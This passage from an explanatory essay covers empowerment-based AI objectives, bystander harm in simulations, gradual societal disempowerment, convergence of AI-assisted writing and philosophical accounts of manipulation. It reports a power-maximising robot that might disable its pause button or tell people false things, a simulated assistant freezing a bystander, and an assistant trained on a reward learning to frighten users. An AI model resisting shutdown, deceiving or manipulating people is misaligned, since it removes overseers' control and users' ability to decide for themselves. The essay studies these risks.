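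Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for people's mistakes. If the shop sends Ruth the wrong one of two books 90% of the time, her channel capacity is still 0.53 bits, because a customer who knew the pattern could order the book she didn't want and usually get the one she did. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends instead on what Ruth is likely to do. If she doesn't know the pattern, she has only a 10% chance of getting whichever book she wants, so her power is very low.

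For the same reason, the robot would limit the number of options it offers people. In one simple model, a person with k options picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how carefully she chooses. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, her power is 1.8 bits with five options, peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19, and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. The robot would therefore offer about 19 options, but she would get the one she wanted only 53% of the time. That figure stays close to half for more careful people because the robot offers them more options. A designer who thought it too low could raise ζ. With ζ at 10, the robot would offer two options, and she would get the one she wanted about 95% of the time.

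Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from its goal cell. The robot didn't know which cell that was and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that an assistant can be useful without knowing what a person wants, at least where one obstacle stands between the person and nearly everything else.

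### When help for one person harms another

An assistant that increases its user's power can reduce someone else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms until nobody else can plan a meeting. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using a simulated grid of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach goals, and an assistant learns to help only the user. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

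They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and trained the assistant in two ways. One rewarded it for the user's empowerment, and the other for helping the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
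| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the largest gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-driven assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it plans around those movements and has less reason to stop them.

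In other layouts, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In one, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because doing so wouldn't help the user. That counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box by accident. So the percentages include cases where the assistant failed to free the bystander as well as cases where it harmed them. They also come from cramped layouts that the program deliberately built around a confined user, and would probably be lower where there is more room.

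The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tested an equally weighted sum of the two in another 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is hard in a crowded office.

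### A fair objective across people and time

Another weakness of a simple sum is that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss, as in the formula of Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew. The sum also ignores inequality, since 3 bits of power for Ruth and 1 for her neighbour count the same as 2 bits each.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a different way to add up power. They list the requirements a measure should meet at each level, then work out which formulas satisfy them.

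| Level | Formula | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | C = 1 once the person has attained it; until then, γ × the expected C at the next step | Attaining a goal sooner counts for more. |
| One person | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | Reliable goals count extra, unreachable goals count for nothing, and power over independent parts of life adds up. |
| Everyone, now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | Everyone counts alike, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. |
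| Everyone, over time | L = −log₂ E[(Σ δᵘ 2^(−ηP))^ρ] | Earlier power counts for more, and steady, predictable power is better than uneven or uncertain power. |

The sums run over goals, then people, then time steps, where u is the number of steps from now. E averages over possible futures. The discount factors γ and δ lie between 0 and 1, and the designer also chooses ζ, ξ, η and ρ. (The paper writes δ as a second γ.) The requirements leave some choices open. For a single goal, Heitzig and Potham took the simplest workable formula, and for time and uncertainty they chose among three that qualified.

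With ξ (xi) at 1, if Ruth has 3 bits of power and her neighbour has 1, their aggregate power is −log₂ (1/8 + 1/2), or about 0.68. If each has 2 bits, it is −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1, so the robot prefers the equal split. With η and ρ also at 1 and discounting ignored, the same arithmetic makes the robot prefer two periods with 2 bits of aggregate power each to one period with 3 bits and one with 1.

The formula also protects a person's last choice. If Ruth and her neighbour have 1 bit each, the sum inside the logarithm is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the neighbour drops to 0 bits, the neighbour's term becomes 1. Ruth's term is always greater than 0, so the sum stays above 1 however powerful she becomes, and no gain for her can make up for the neighbour's loss.

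That guarantee is weaker in a larger group. Three people with 1 bit each have an aggregate of about −0.58. If the robot takes the last choice from one of them and gives the other two 10 bits each, the aggregate rises to just below 0, so the robot would approve. By the paper's general result, the guarantee holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. To protect one person against gains to 8 billion others, someone would have to set ξ to about 33. The robot would then attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power, and a small gain for that person would outweigh enormous gains for everyone else. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

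### How such a robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot that aims at human power in general can still be useful to someone who just wants a book, because following instructions is a good way to give people power. If the robot commits to fetching whatever Ruth asks for, it puts many goals within her reach, and she can plan around what it will do. So it should make such commitments whenever it can, without guessing what she will ask for.

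The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose Ruth gives or confirms the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay lowers her score for attaining her intended goal by 1%. The score is 0.89 if the robot acts on her first command, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once and then obeys. If it never obeyed, she would have no power to get the outcome she wanted. The robot's obedience answers one worry about strict agency rules, which is that they might block a mortgage application because a mortgage closes off other options. But the calculation assumes that the robot considers only her present power. A robot that also considers her future power could refuse an irreversible command, such as exchanging her pension for an annuity, if it expected her to lose more power later than she gained now.

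The predictions about switching the robot off are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would end its help permanently. It might also disable the pause button. In one of the paper's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot keeps the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at each step is below about 1 in 11. That limit falls as the robot becomes more useful, so corrigibility would become less secure. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, because the robot would disable the button only when doing so increased human power as they measure it. But people would most need the button if the robot's estimate of human power were wrong, and the robot would be using that same estimate to decide whether to keep the button working.

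The robot might also mislead people about one another. Suppose Ruth's neighbours would each save water in a drought if they believed the others were doing so, and the reservoir would last if they all did. The robot could falsely tell each of them that the others had already started. The lie would leave everyone with more options, so it would score well on the measure. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and the robot's predictions.

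These predictions come from small theoretical models. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and Heitzig and Potham ask other researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

### Power and authenticity

By December, Ruth no longer thinks of ordering anything but detective novels, although the shop will still send her any of the eight books. Her channel capacity is still 3 bits, as it was in January. The measure based on goals doesn't change either, because it depends on whether she would get a naval history if she wanted one, and she would. An assistant could steer her choices for a year without lowering either score.

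Effective empowerment does change, because it depends on what she chooses. If she orders a detective novel 93% of the time and each of the other seven books 1% of the time, it falls to about 0.56 bits. But it would fall just as far if she had read widely for forty years and decided that she liked detective novels best. It would be highest if she chose by rolling an eight-sided die. A fall in effective empowerment therefore shows that her choices have narrowed, but not whether the narrowing was her own doing.

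A defender can reply that this kind of assistant has less reason to steer her, since it gains nothing from her approval. That is an advantage over training on ratings, but the assistant can still have other motives to steer her, as the drought example shows. It would also have no reason to stop an advertiser from steering her if all eight books stayed available.

Keeping options open also makes steering easier to undo. If Ruth tires of detective novels, she can order something else next Saturday, which she couldn't do if the shop had dropped the other titles. Heitzig and Potham's measure can take account of what she knows, so her score could fall if she forgot how to find a naval history, but it would not change if she only stopped wanting one. The heir to the rich sect would score very well, since he has the means to reach almost any goal and nothing in the formula depends on how he came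 by his own. Making power the objective protects agency much better than autonomy, so a designer who cared about both would need a separate rule about influence.

### Which options matter

Counting options can also favour trivial choices. Deciding whether to have an operation counts as 1 bit, while choosing among 16 ice-cream flavours counts as 4. An assistant that could preserve only one of these choices would preserve the choice of ice cream. The goal-sum formula of Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew had a related problem, because its result depended on how finely the designer divided up a person's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the robot's model as a possible goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But the result would then depend on how finely the model distinguishes states, and a model could easily represent ice cream in more detail than surgery.

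Looking further ahead helps with many important choices. The operation may decide whether the person can walk, work and travel in ten years, and each of those abilities makes many other goals achievable. A robot that considers future power would therefore tend to protect people's health, money and education without anyone telling it that these matter.

The designer could also give some goals more weight than others. Heitzig and Potham propose that a robot could start out ignorant of people's goals and gradually give more weight to those that people seem to have. This would put it between their approach and an assistance game, but the robot would be back to guessing what people want. If the weights followed Ruth's current tastes, detective novels would count for more each month, and the assistant could raise her measured power by encouraging her to want whatever was easiest to get.

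Without weights, the measure has particular trouble with choices that matter for their own sake. A family deciding whether to take a dying parent off a ventilator has two options, and neither leads to many further options. The robot would count this choice as 1 bit, the same as a choice between two flavours of ice cream.

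## The argument that societies can lose control while each user is served

Suppose Ruth's assistant respects her wishes, tells her the truth, keeps her options open and, unlike some of the simulated assistants, doesn't harm bystanders. Suppose also that everyone else in the country has one just as good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could still lose control of their economy, culture and government, even if each AI system were aligned with its designers' intentions.

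The argument is that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's participation. People steer institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because institutions can do little unless enough people are willing to do the work. This implicit influence is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it. It weakens as AI systems replace human work and judgement, and voting and buying may then count for less too. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

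### How a government could stop needing its citizens

Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue. A long general strike would cut off most of its income and close its hospitals, so the government has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content. Then AI systems take over most jobs, and taxes on the companies that run these systems supply 90% of revenue. A strike by the remaining workers now threatens at most a tenth of the government's income.

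Ministers first ask AI systems which laws to pass. Later they have the systems draft the laws, and eventually they rely on them to explain existing law. Each step is sensible if the systems do the work better. But ministers lose the knowledge they would need to question the advice, and a department that insists on human review falls behind those that don't. Citizens still vote, but the officials they elect barely understand the decisions they approve, and the government loses little by ignoring complaints.

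David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is an aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, strongly endorses the paper but doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working. On both accounts, citizens have leverage because the state needs them.

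The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings knew this when they gave up powers. The example fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

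### How the losses reinforce each other

A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to spend on lobbying, and a reason to lobby for rules that favour AI. If AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, voters may come to see handing decisions to AI as normal, or even admirable. Those voters will be slower to demand limits on it, and the government they would turn to may depend on taxes from the companies it would be limiting.

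The same links could keep things going well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still own the capital when AI does all the work, so the income would go to them. They could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. AI might supply most of the culture, but people with money would decide what sold. Defenders of the paper answer that culture shapes what people want to buy, so whoever produces it also influences demand. This is the same problem of changing preferences that arose with Alice and Bob, but for a whole society.

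Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. In them, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict and organised resistance. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the loss of control as automatic. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would be much more effective early on than after AI had taken over most of the work.

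### Many voters with one adviser

Shared advice can weaken collective judgement even while people keep their jobs and votes. Suppose 1,001 residents of Ruth's town vote on two designs for a flood barrier, one of which is better. Each resident picks the better design 55% of the time, independently of the rest. Individual mistakes mostly cancel out, so the majority is right 99.9% of the time. (The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result in 1785.)

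An AI model that is right 80% of the time on such questions would be a much better judge than any resident, but everyone who follows it would be wrong on the same questions.

| Residents who follow the model | How often the average resident is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 57% | 87% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| All 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

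Each follower gains from the advice, but the town does worse. Once about 91 residents follow the model, a mistake by the model will more likely than not make the majority vote wrong. The result also becomes more misleading. Independent residents would split roughly 55 to 45, but if everyone followed the model, the vote would be unanimous even though all 1,001 votes reflected a single judgement.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. If the residents were divided equally among five models, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Real models' mistakes overlap more than this example assumes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60%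 of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance 33% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The example overstates how independent voters are, because real voters already share newspapers, parties and prejudices. A model that was almost never wrong would also be more accurate than the vote. And many votes are about what people want, so they may have no right answer. In those cases a shared leaning would make the town's aims more uniform, and the vote count wouldn't show whether residents had come to those aims themselves.

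### Whether AI makes people more alike

In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned on human feedback. The tuned model made different writers' essays more alike, but the basic one did not. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) counts this among the first experiments to show that writing with AI makes content more uniform. Most of the effect came from sentences the model supplied. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed just as varied, which suggests that the model had not changed how they thought, at least within one session.

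The effect can be large when people ask for ideas. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with somebody else's, compared with none in the comparison group. Nine ChatGPT users separately chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In an earlier experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, with 293 writers of very short stories, individuals gained while the group lost, as in the flood vote. Judges rated the stories of writers who could see up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful, but those stories resembled one another more.

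Exposure to AI ideas doesn't always have this effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Heavy exposure to the AI ideas made the group's own ideas more diverse but no more creative. These participants had to think of their own ideas after reading a few examples, whereas the toy inventors could use what ChatGPT gave them. How people use an assistant may therefore matter as much as whether they use one.

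Outside the laboratory, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages were weaker in research abstracts written since language models became common, and weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts. The study treats the second drop as an upper bound, because few researchers have a model rewrite everything.

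Switching to another company's model may not restore the variety. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which writing converged even though people used models from different companies. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models mathematically how convergence can build up. In a simple version, two writers start at 0 and 10 on a scale of style and share an assistant that adopts their average, 5. If each moves halfway towards it, they reach 2.5 and 7.5, then 3.75 and 6.25, and the gap keeps halving. An assistant that adapts to each writer separately can preserve the difference.

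This is better evidence about wording and ideas than about opinions. A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues comes closest to testing opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. So a model's leaning can move many users in the same direction, but the researchers chose a strong leaning and measured its effect straight away. Nobody has yet shown that years of ordinary use make a population's political judgements more alike.

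### Asking the assistants for help

If everyone has a truthful and capable assistant, they could ask it whether they are losing control and what to do about it. Ruth could ask whether people like her will still have a say in ten years. Shareholders could ask before letting AI run their company, and ministers could ask before automating a department. They wouldn't need to care about humanity to ask, because people with power generally want to keep it. As Duvenaud acknowledges, Ryan Greenblatt and others have pointed out that assistants aligned with a person or organisation would naturally start working on this problem for them.

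*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops the reply, arguing that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading states. If assistants warned them that their present course would end in their own loss of power, they would have strong reason to negotiate, and AI could help them reach a deal. A gradual loss would also leave time to understand the problem and respond. Handing over decisions does not always mean losing control, since a competent, loyal assistant may get people more of what they want than they could get themselves. In the notes' estimate, all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

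This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose control. It helps Ruth much less, because even if it is right, most people might still lose power to the few who own the capital and run the government. She would lose as much agency if thirty people with excellent AI assistants controlled her country as she would if AI systems did.

Supporters of the paper first answer that competition can defeat people who understand exactly what is happening. Whether it does depends largely on whether keeping humans in charge sets a company back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose there are two companies of equal size, and one lets its AI run everything and grows by 10% a year. If human control shrinks the other by 5% once but doesn't slow its growth, that company's share of their combined size falls from 50% to about 49% and stays there. If human control instead lowers its growth to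 9% a year, its share falls to 45% after 20 years and 29% after a century. Critics expect a small, one-time loss, because an AI could pursue profit just as hard and still let people decide how to spend it. Supporters expect slow human review to remain a handicap.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the paper gives no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, and that checks and balances are more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't require collusion, because competition pushes each owner to give an AI more freedom. In his view, people would have to coordinate to stop this, and they have already struggled to coordinate on slowing AI development.

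Good advice doesn't guarantee cooperation. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have done less than those warnings call for. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Duvenaud imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might race to make binding threats, or reject a power-sharing deal for fear that it would leave their side helpless later. He was unsure which would happen, and said his question was whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

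The reply also depends on people asking the right questions and wanting honest answers. By the time Ruth's say in politics is at risk, years of advice may have shaped what she thinks is worth asking. Many people might prefer an assistant that plays down distant dangers, and companies would sell them one. The notes' attempt at the best case for the paper describes such a world. If most assistants run on a few similar models, nearly all of them may overlook the same danger. Mowshowitz grants that asking an aligned AI how to prevent the loss could work if nobody has already taken irreversible steps.

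Some of these disagreements are open to evidence:

| Question | Would favour the argument | Would favour the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Do better advisers help rivals cooperate? | In negotiation experiments, stronger AI delegates for every side lead to fewer stable agreements. | Stronger delegates for every side lead to more. |
| Does human control keep costing more? | Organisations that require human approval lose ground year after year. | They lose a little at first and then keep pace. |
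| Do states still respond to citizens they don't need? | As wages supply less of a state's revenue, its policies follow ordinary voters' wishes less closely. | Policies follow voters' wishes as closely as before. |
| Do people act on warnings? | Users choose assistants that reassure them, or ignore the ones that warn them. | Users ask about long-term risks and change course. |

States that live on oil revenue offer tentative early evidence on the third question, since many of them are undemocratic and depend little on taxing their citizens' work. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so whether a state is already democratic when the money arrives may matter more than the source of the money.

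## Which influence counts as manipulation

Everyone in this debate needs a way to tell manipulation from acceptable influence. Critics of intent alignment fear that assistants will manipulate people, its defenders expect aligned assistants not to, and a designer who made human power the objective would have to add a rule against manipulation. Defining manipulation as whatever falls between rational persuasion and coercion is too broad. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview gives the panel little evidence of what he is usually like and doesn't coerce them, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator.

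The definition of manipulation affects what a developer must do to comply with a ban on it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells them to be ashamed of ordering a meal. If manipulation has to be hidden, this message may not qualify, because the user can see what the assistant is doing. The developer could then comply by making sure users always know when the assistant is trying to influence them. If open pressure can be manipulative, the developer has to remove the shaming.

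### Five accounts of manipulation

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This fits subliminal advertising as people once imagined it, where a hidden message makes a cinema audience buy cola without thinking, but it fits little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and notes that none of them completely bypasses the target's deliberation. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include wearing a suit to an interview and putting graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Massimo Renzo has proposed that manipulators turn a person's ability to respond to reasons against them, leading them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This is more plausible, though it leaves open which reasons count.

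Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. Shakespeare's Iago leaves Othello with false beliefs, misplaced suspicions and a murderous jealousy. But most people would also call it manipulative when a teenager nags her father for a new phone until he gives in, even though she hasn't tricked him.

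In Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation also depends on the influencer's own standards, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred. A case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill tests it. A father doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York because he thinks it's dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so the emotion is fitting by his own standards, and Noggle's account seems to imply that he didn't manipulate her.

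Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. Iago puts no such pressure on Othello, so most people who write about manipulative pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. In 2025, Noggle tried to cover both forms by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Othello's mistake is to believe Iago, and the father's is to give in to his nagging daughter against his better judgement.

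In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence on someone's decisions. This explains why people who discover it feel like puppets, since they thought a decision was their own and then learned that someone else had arranged it. An advertisement made to look like a news article works this way, because readers judge it as news. Someone can hide an influence without lying, so on this account true statements can manipulate too.

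In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies that some manipulation happens in full view. The father's guilt trip is one example. In another, an employee competing for promotion openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues had already considered cases like these. They say the employee coerced the colleague if she couldn't resist, and that bad reasons persuaded her if she could have resisted but didn't. That is consistent, but it means obvious guilt trips and nagging aren't manipulation. Hidden influence isn't always manipulation, either. Klenk notes that a patient may not notice a nurse helping with an operation, but the nurse hasn't manipulated anyone.

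Klenk argues that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They want a certain effect and choose their method without regard to whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want. He first called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. His account covers some cases that accounts based on trickery don't. For example, people often share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether anyone believes it.

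The interview suit is a problem for this view too, because the applicant wears it to make a good impression and may not care whether the panel learns anything from it. The father may well think that his fear is an excellent reason for his daughter to stay at home and that he is making her aware of it. If so, he isn't indifferent to reasons, although Klenk uses him as an example of manipulation.

Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, judges manipulation by how closely an influence resembles the clearest cases. Barnhill has suggested that in practice people should identify what worries them about an influence and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

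### True facts in a chosen order

Suppose Ruth wants to put her £80,000 inheritance into a bookshop her nephew plans to open. Her assistant has good evidence that she would lose most of the money and regret it. It tells her every relevant fact and nothing false, but chooses the order and emphasis to change her mind. It opens with three local shops that failed, dwells on what the loss would mean for her retirement, and leaves her nephew's fairly careful business plan until the end. Ruth puts the money in a savings account instead, and ten years later she is glad she did.

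| Account | Did the assistant manipulate Ruth? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No if this means avoiding her deliberation altogether, because she thought it over. Yes if any non-rational influence counts, because the order of the facts isn't a reason. |
| Trickery | Only if she ended up more frightened than the risk warranted, or gave the failed shops more attention than they deserved. |
| Pressure | No. She would have paid no price for ignoring the advice. |
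| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she could easily have realised that the assistant was arguing for one side. |
| Indifference | Yes if it would have used any order that worked. No if it chose this one because it showed her what mattered most. |

The decision was good for Ruth, but that changes none of these verdicts. It would matter on Barnhill's version of trickery, which requires the faulty belief or emotion to be of a kind that typically isn't in the person's interest. Susser and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone who shouldn't drink plans an evening of martinis. Her friends share accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain, knowing that she will see them and that she worries about her weight. She decides not to drink and agrees this is the better choice. Susser and colleagues still count this as manipulation because her friends secretly steered her decision.

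The accounts also recommend different remedies. The assistant could start by telling Ruth that it thinks she should keep the money and has put the reasons for keeping it first. Its influence would then no longer be hidden, and she could discount its advice as she would a barrister's speech. But if the stories about failed shops left her far more frightened than they should have, the disclosure might not reduce her fear. A developer worried about trickery would also have to check whether users' fears matched the risks.

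No one could settle the question of indifference from the transcript alone, either. One assistant might send Ruth a message because it puts the most important facts first, while another might send the same message to frighten her into keeping her savings.

### Nudges and defaults

An assistant has to put some fact first, just as a form has to list some option first. Defenders of nudges often argue that because some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway train where passengers can't help bumping into one another. One passenger deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, Ruth's assistant must choose some order, but that doesn't entitle it to choose whichever order best controls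 her.

It can be hard to say whether a default option manipulates people. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79% agreed.

The default made a large difference, but the opt-out version produced almost the same result as an active choice. The opt-in version seems to have kept people from an option they would otherwise have taken. The choices were hypothetical, so real decisions might differ. Still, an official who chose the opt-out default because it matched what most people would decide for themselves could fairly deny tricking anyone. The official would find it harder to answer Klenk, because the default works whether or not anyone learns a reason to donate.

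Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They think nutrition labels are fine because shoppers can tell what the labels are for. They are less sure about the state of Minnesota's message that 90% of residents pay their taxes. The message was true, but its purpose may have been hidden. People don't have to understand the psychology of a nudge for it to be open, but they need a roughly correct idea of who is trying to influence them and why. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the health warnings on cigarettes to turn smokers into drinkers, those warnings would have been manipulative.

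Openness may do less to protect people than this suggests. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their own end-of-life care. The form had a default, and the researchers told participants about it either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced them. If manipulation must be hidden, then disclosing the default ended any manipulation, even though it barely changed people's choices.

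Manipulation can also benefit the person and even support a decision she made freely. For example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend exaggerates how lonely the partner made her, and she stays away. Few people would condemn the friend overall, but most would have preferred an honest way of helping. This is a good reason to ask separately whether someone was manipulated and whether it was wrong on balance. Klenk takes a fairly strict view of beneficial nudges. He told the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research organisation, that the manipulator's negligence is always a failing.

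### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires intent. They argue that people expect accidents and natural causes to affect them in ways they don't notice, but don't expect others to interfere secretly. Marcia Baron has a less demanding standard, under which someone can manipulate others without realizing it, by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne gives the example of a woman whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. She may be manipulating them even though she has no conscious wish to do so.

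A trained system's intent is harder to identify. Suppose a developer trains Ruth's assistant by rewarding it whenever a user keeps their savings. The assistant tries thousands of ways of presenting the facts, and training strengthens those that are followed by a reward. Opening with frightening stories works best, so the assistant learns to do that. Nobody at the company chose this method or knows about it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system can also pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating what people have written.

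A user whom an assistant had frightened into a decision would take little comfort in the argument that manipulation requires a human kind of intention, and that the assistant therefore hadn't manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues suggest a less demanding definition of intent: a system intends to influence someone if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that influence affects some objective. It's unclear whether anyone could test for this. An assistant that has merely learned a successful habit might not intend anything even in this sense. One might then say that it manipulates only in a loose sense, or blame its designers for not taking enough care.

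The indifference account adapts more easily, because Klenk now states it in terms of what an influence is for. The assistant opens with frightening stories because they kept people's savings in the bank, and the training would have favoured them whether or not they helped anyone understand the risk. The method is therefore indifferent to reasons, whether or not the assistant has a mind. Klenk's Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, similarly proposes considering all non-accidental influence, so as to include recommender systems and generative AI. This would exclude a random glitch that happened to frighten one user.

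Suppose it had instead turned out in training that clear, balanced explanations kept people's savings safest. The assistant would give excellent explanations, but only because they worked, so it would still be indifferent to reasons and, oddly, would still count as manipulative on Klenk's account. Klenk could reply that a careless driver who gets home safely was still careless. That reply has some force, because the assistant might start frightening people as soon as that worked better. A developer could reduce this risk by also rewarding the assistant for what users understood, for example by checking whether Ruth could explain both the case for her nephew's shop and the case against it.

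Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. One reason in favour is that an assistant that habitually alarms people does so in far more conversations than any financial adviser could.

### Why autonomy matters

Ruth's assistant gave her honest recommendations, with reasons she could check, throughout the year in which she came to read only detective novels, so there is no single message to object to. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm from companion chatbots often comes from the whole course of the relationship, in which each reply may be warm, fluent and suited to the moment. To judge whether Ruth's assistant wronged her, we therefore have to ask whether her tastes at the end of the year are her own.

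Even with ordinary manipulation, why it is wrong depends on what autonomy is. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation damages both a person's competence to decide and the authenticity of the decision. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the manipulated person still makes her own choice, so the wrong has relatively little to do with autonomy. Buss seems right if autonomy requires only the ability to choose, but Susser and colleagues have the stronger argument if it requires acting for reasons that one would still endorse after learning where they came from.

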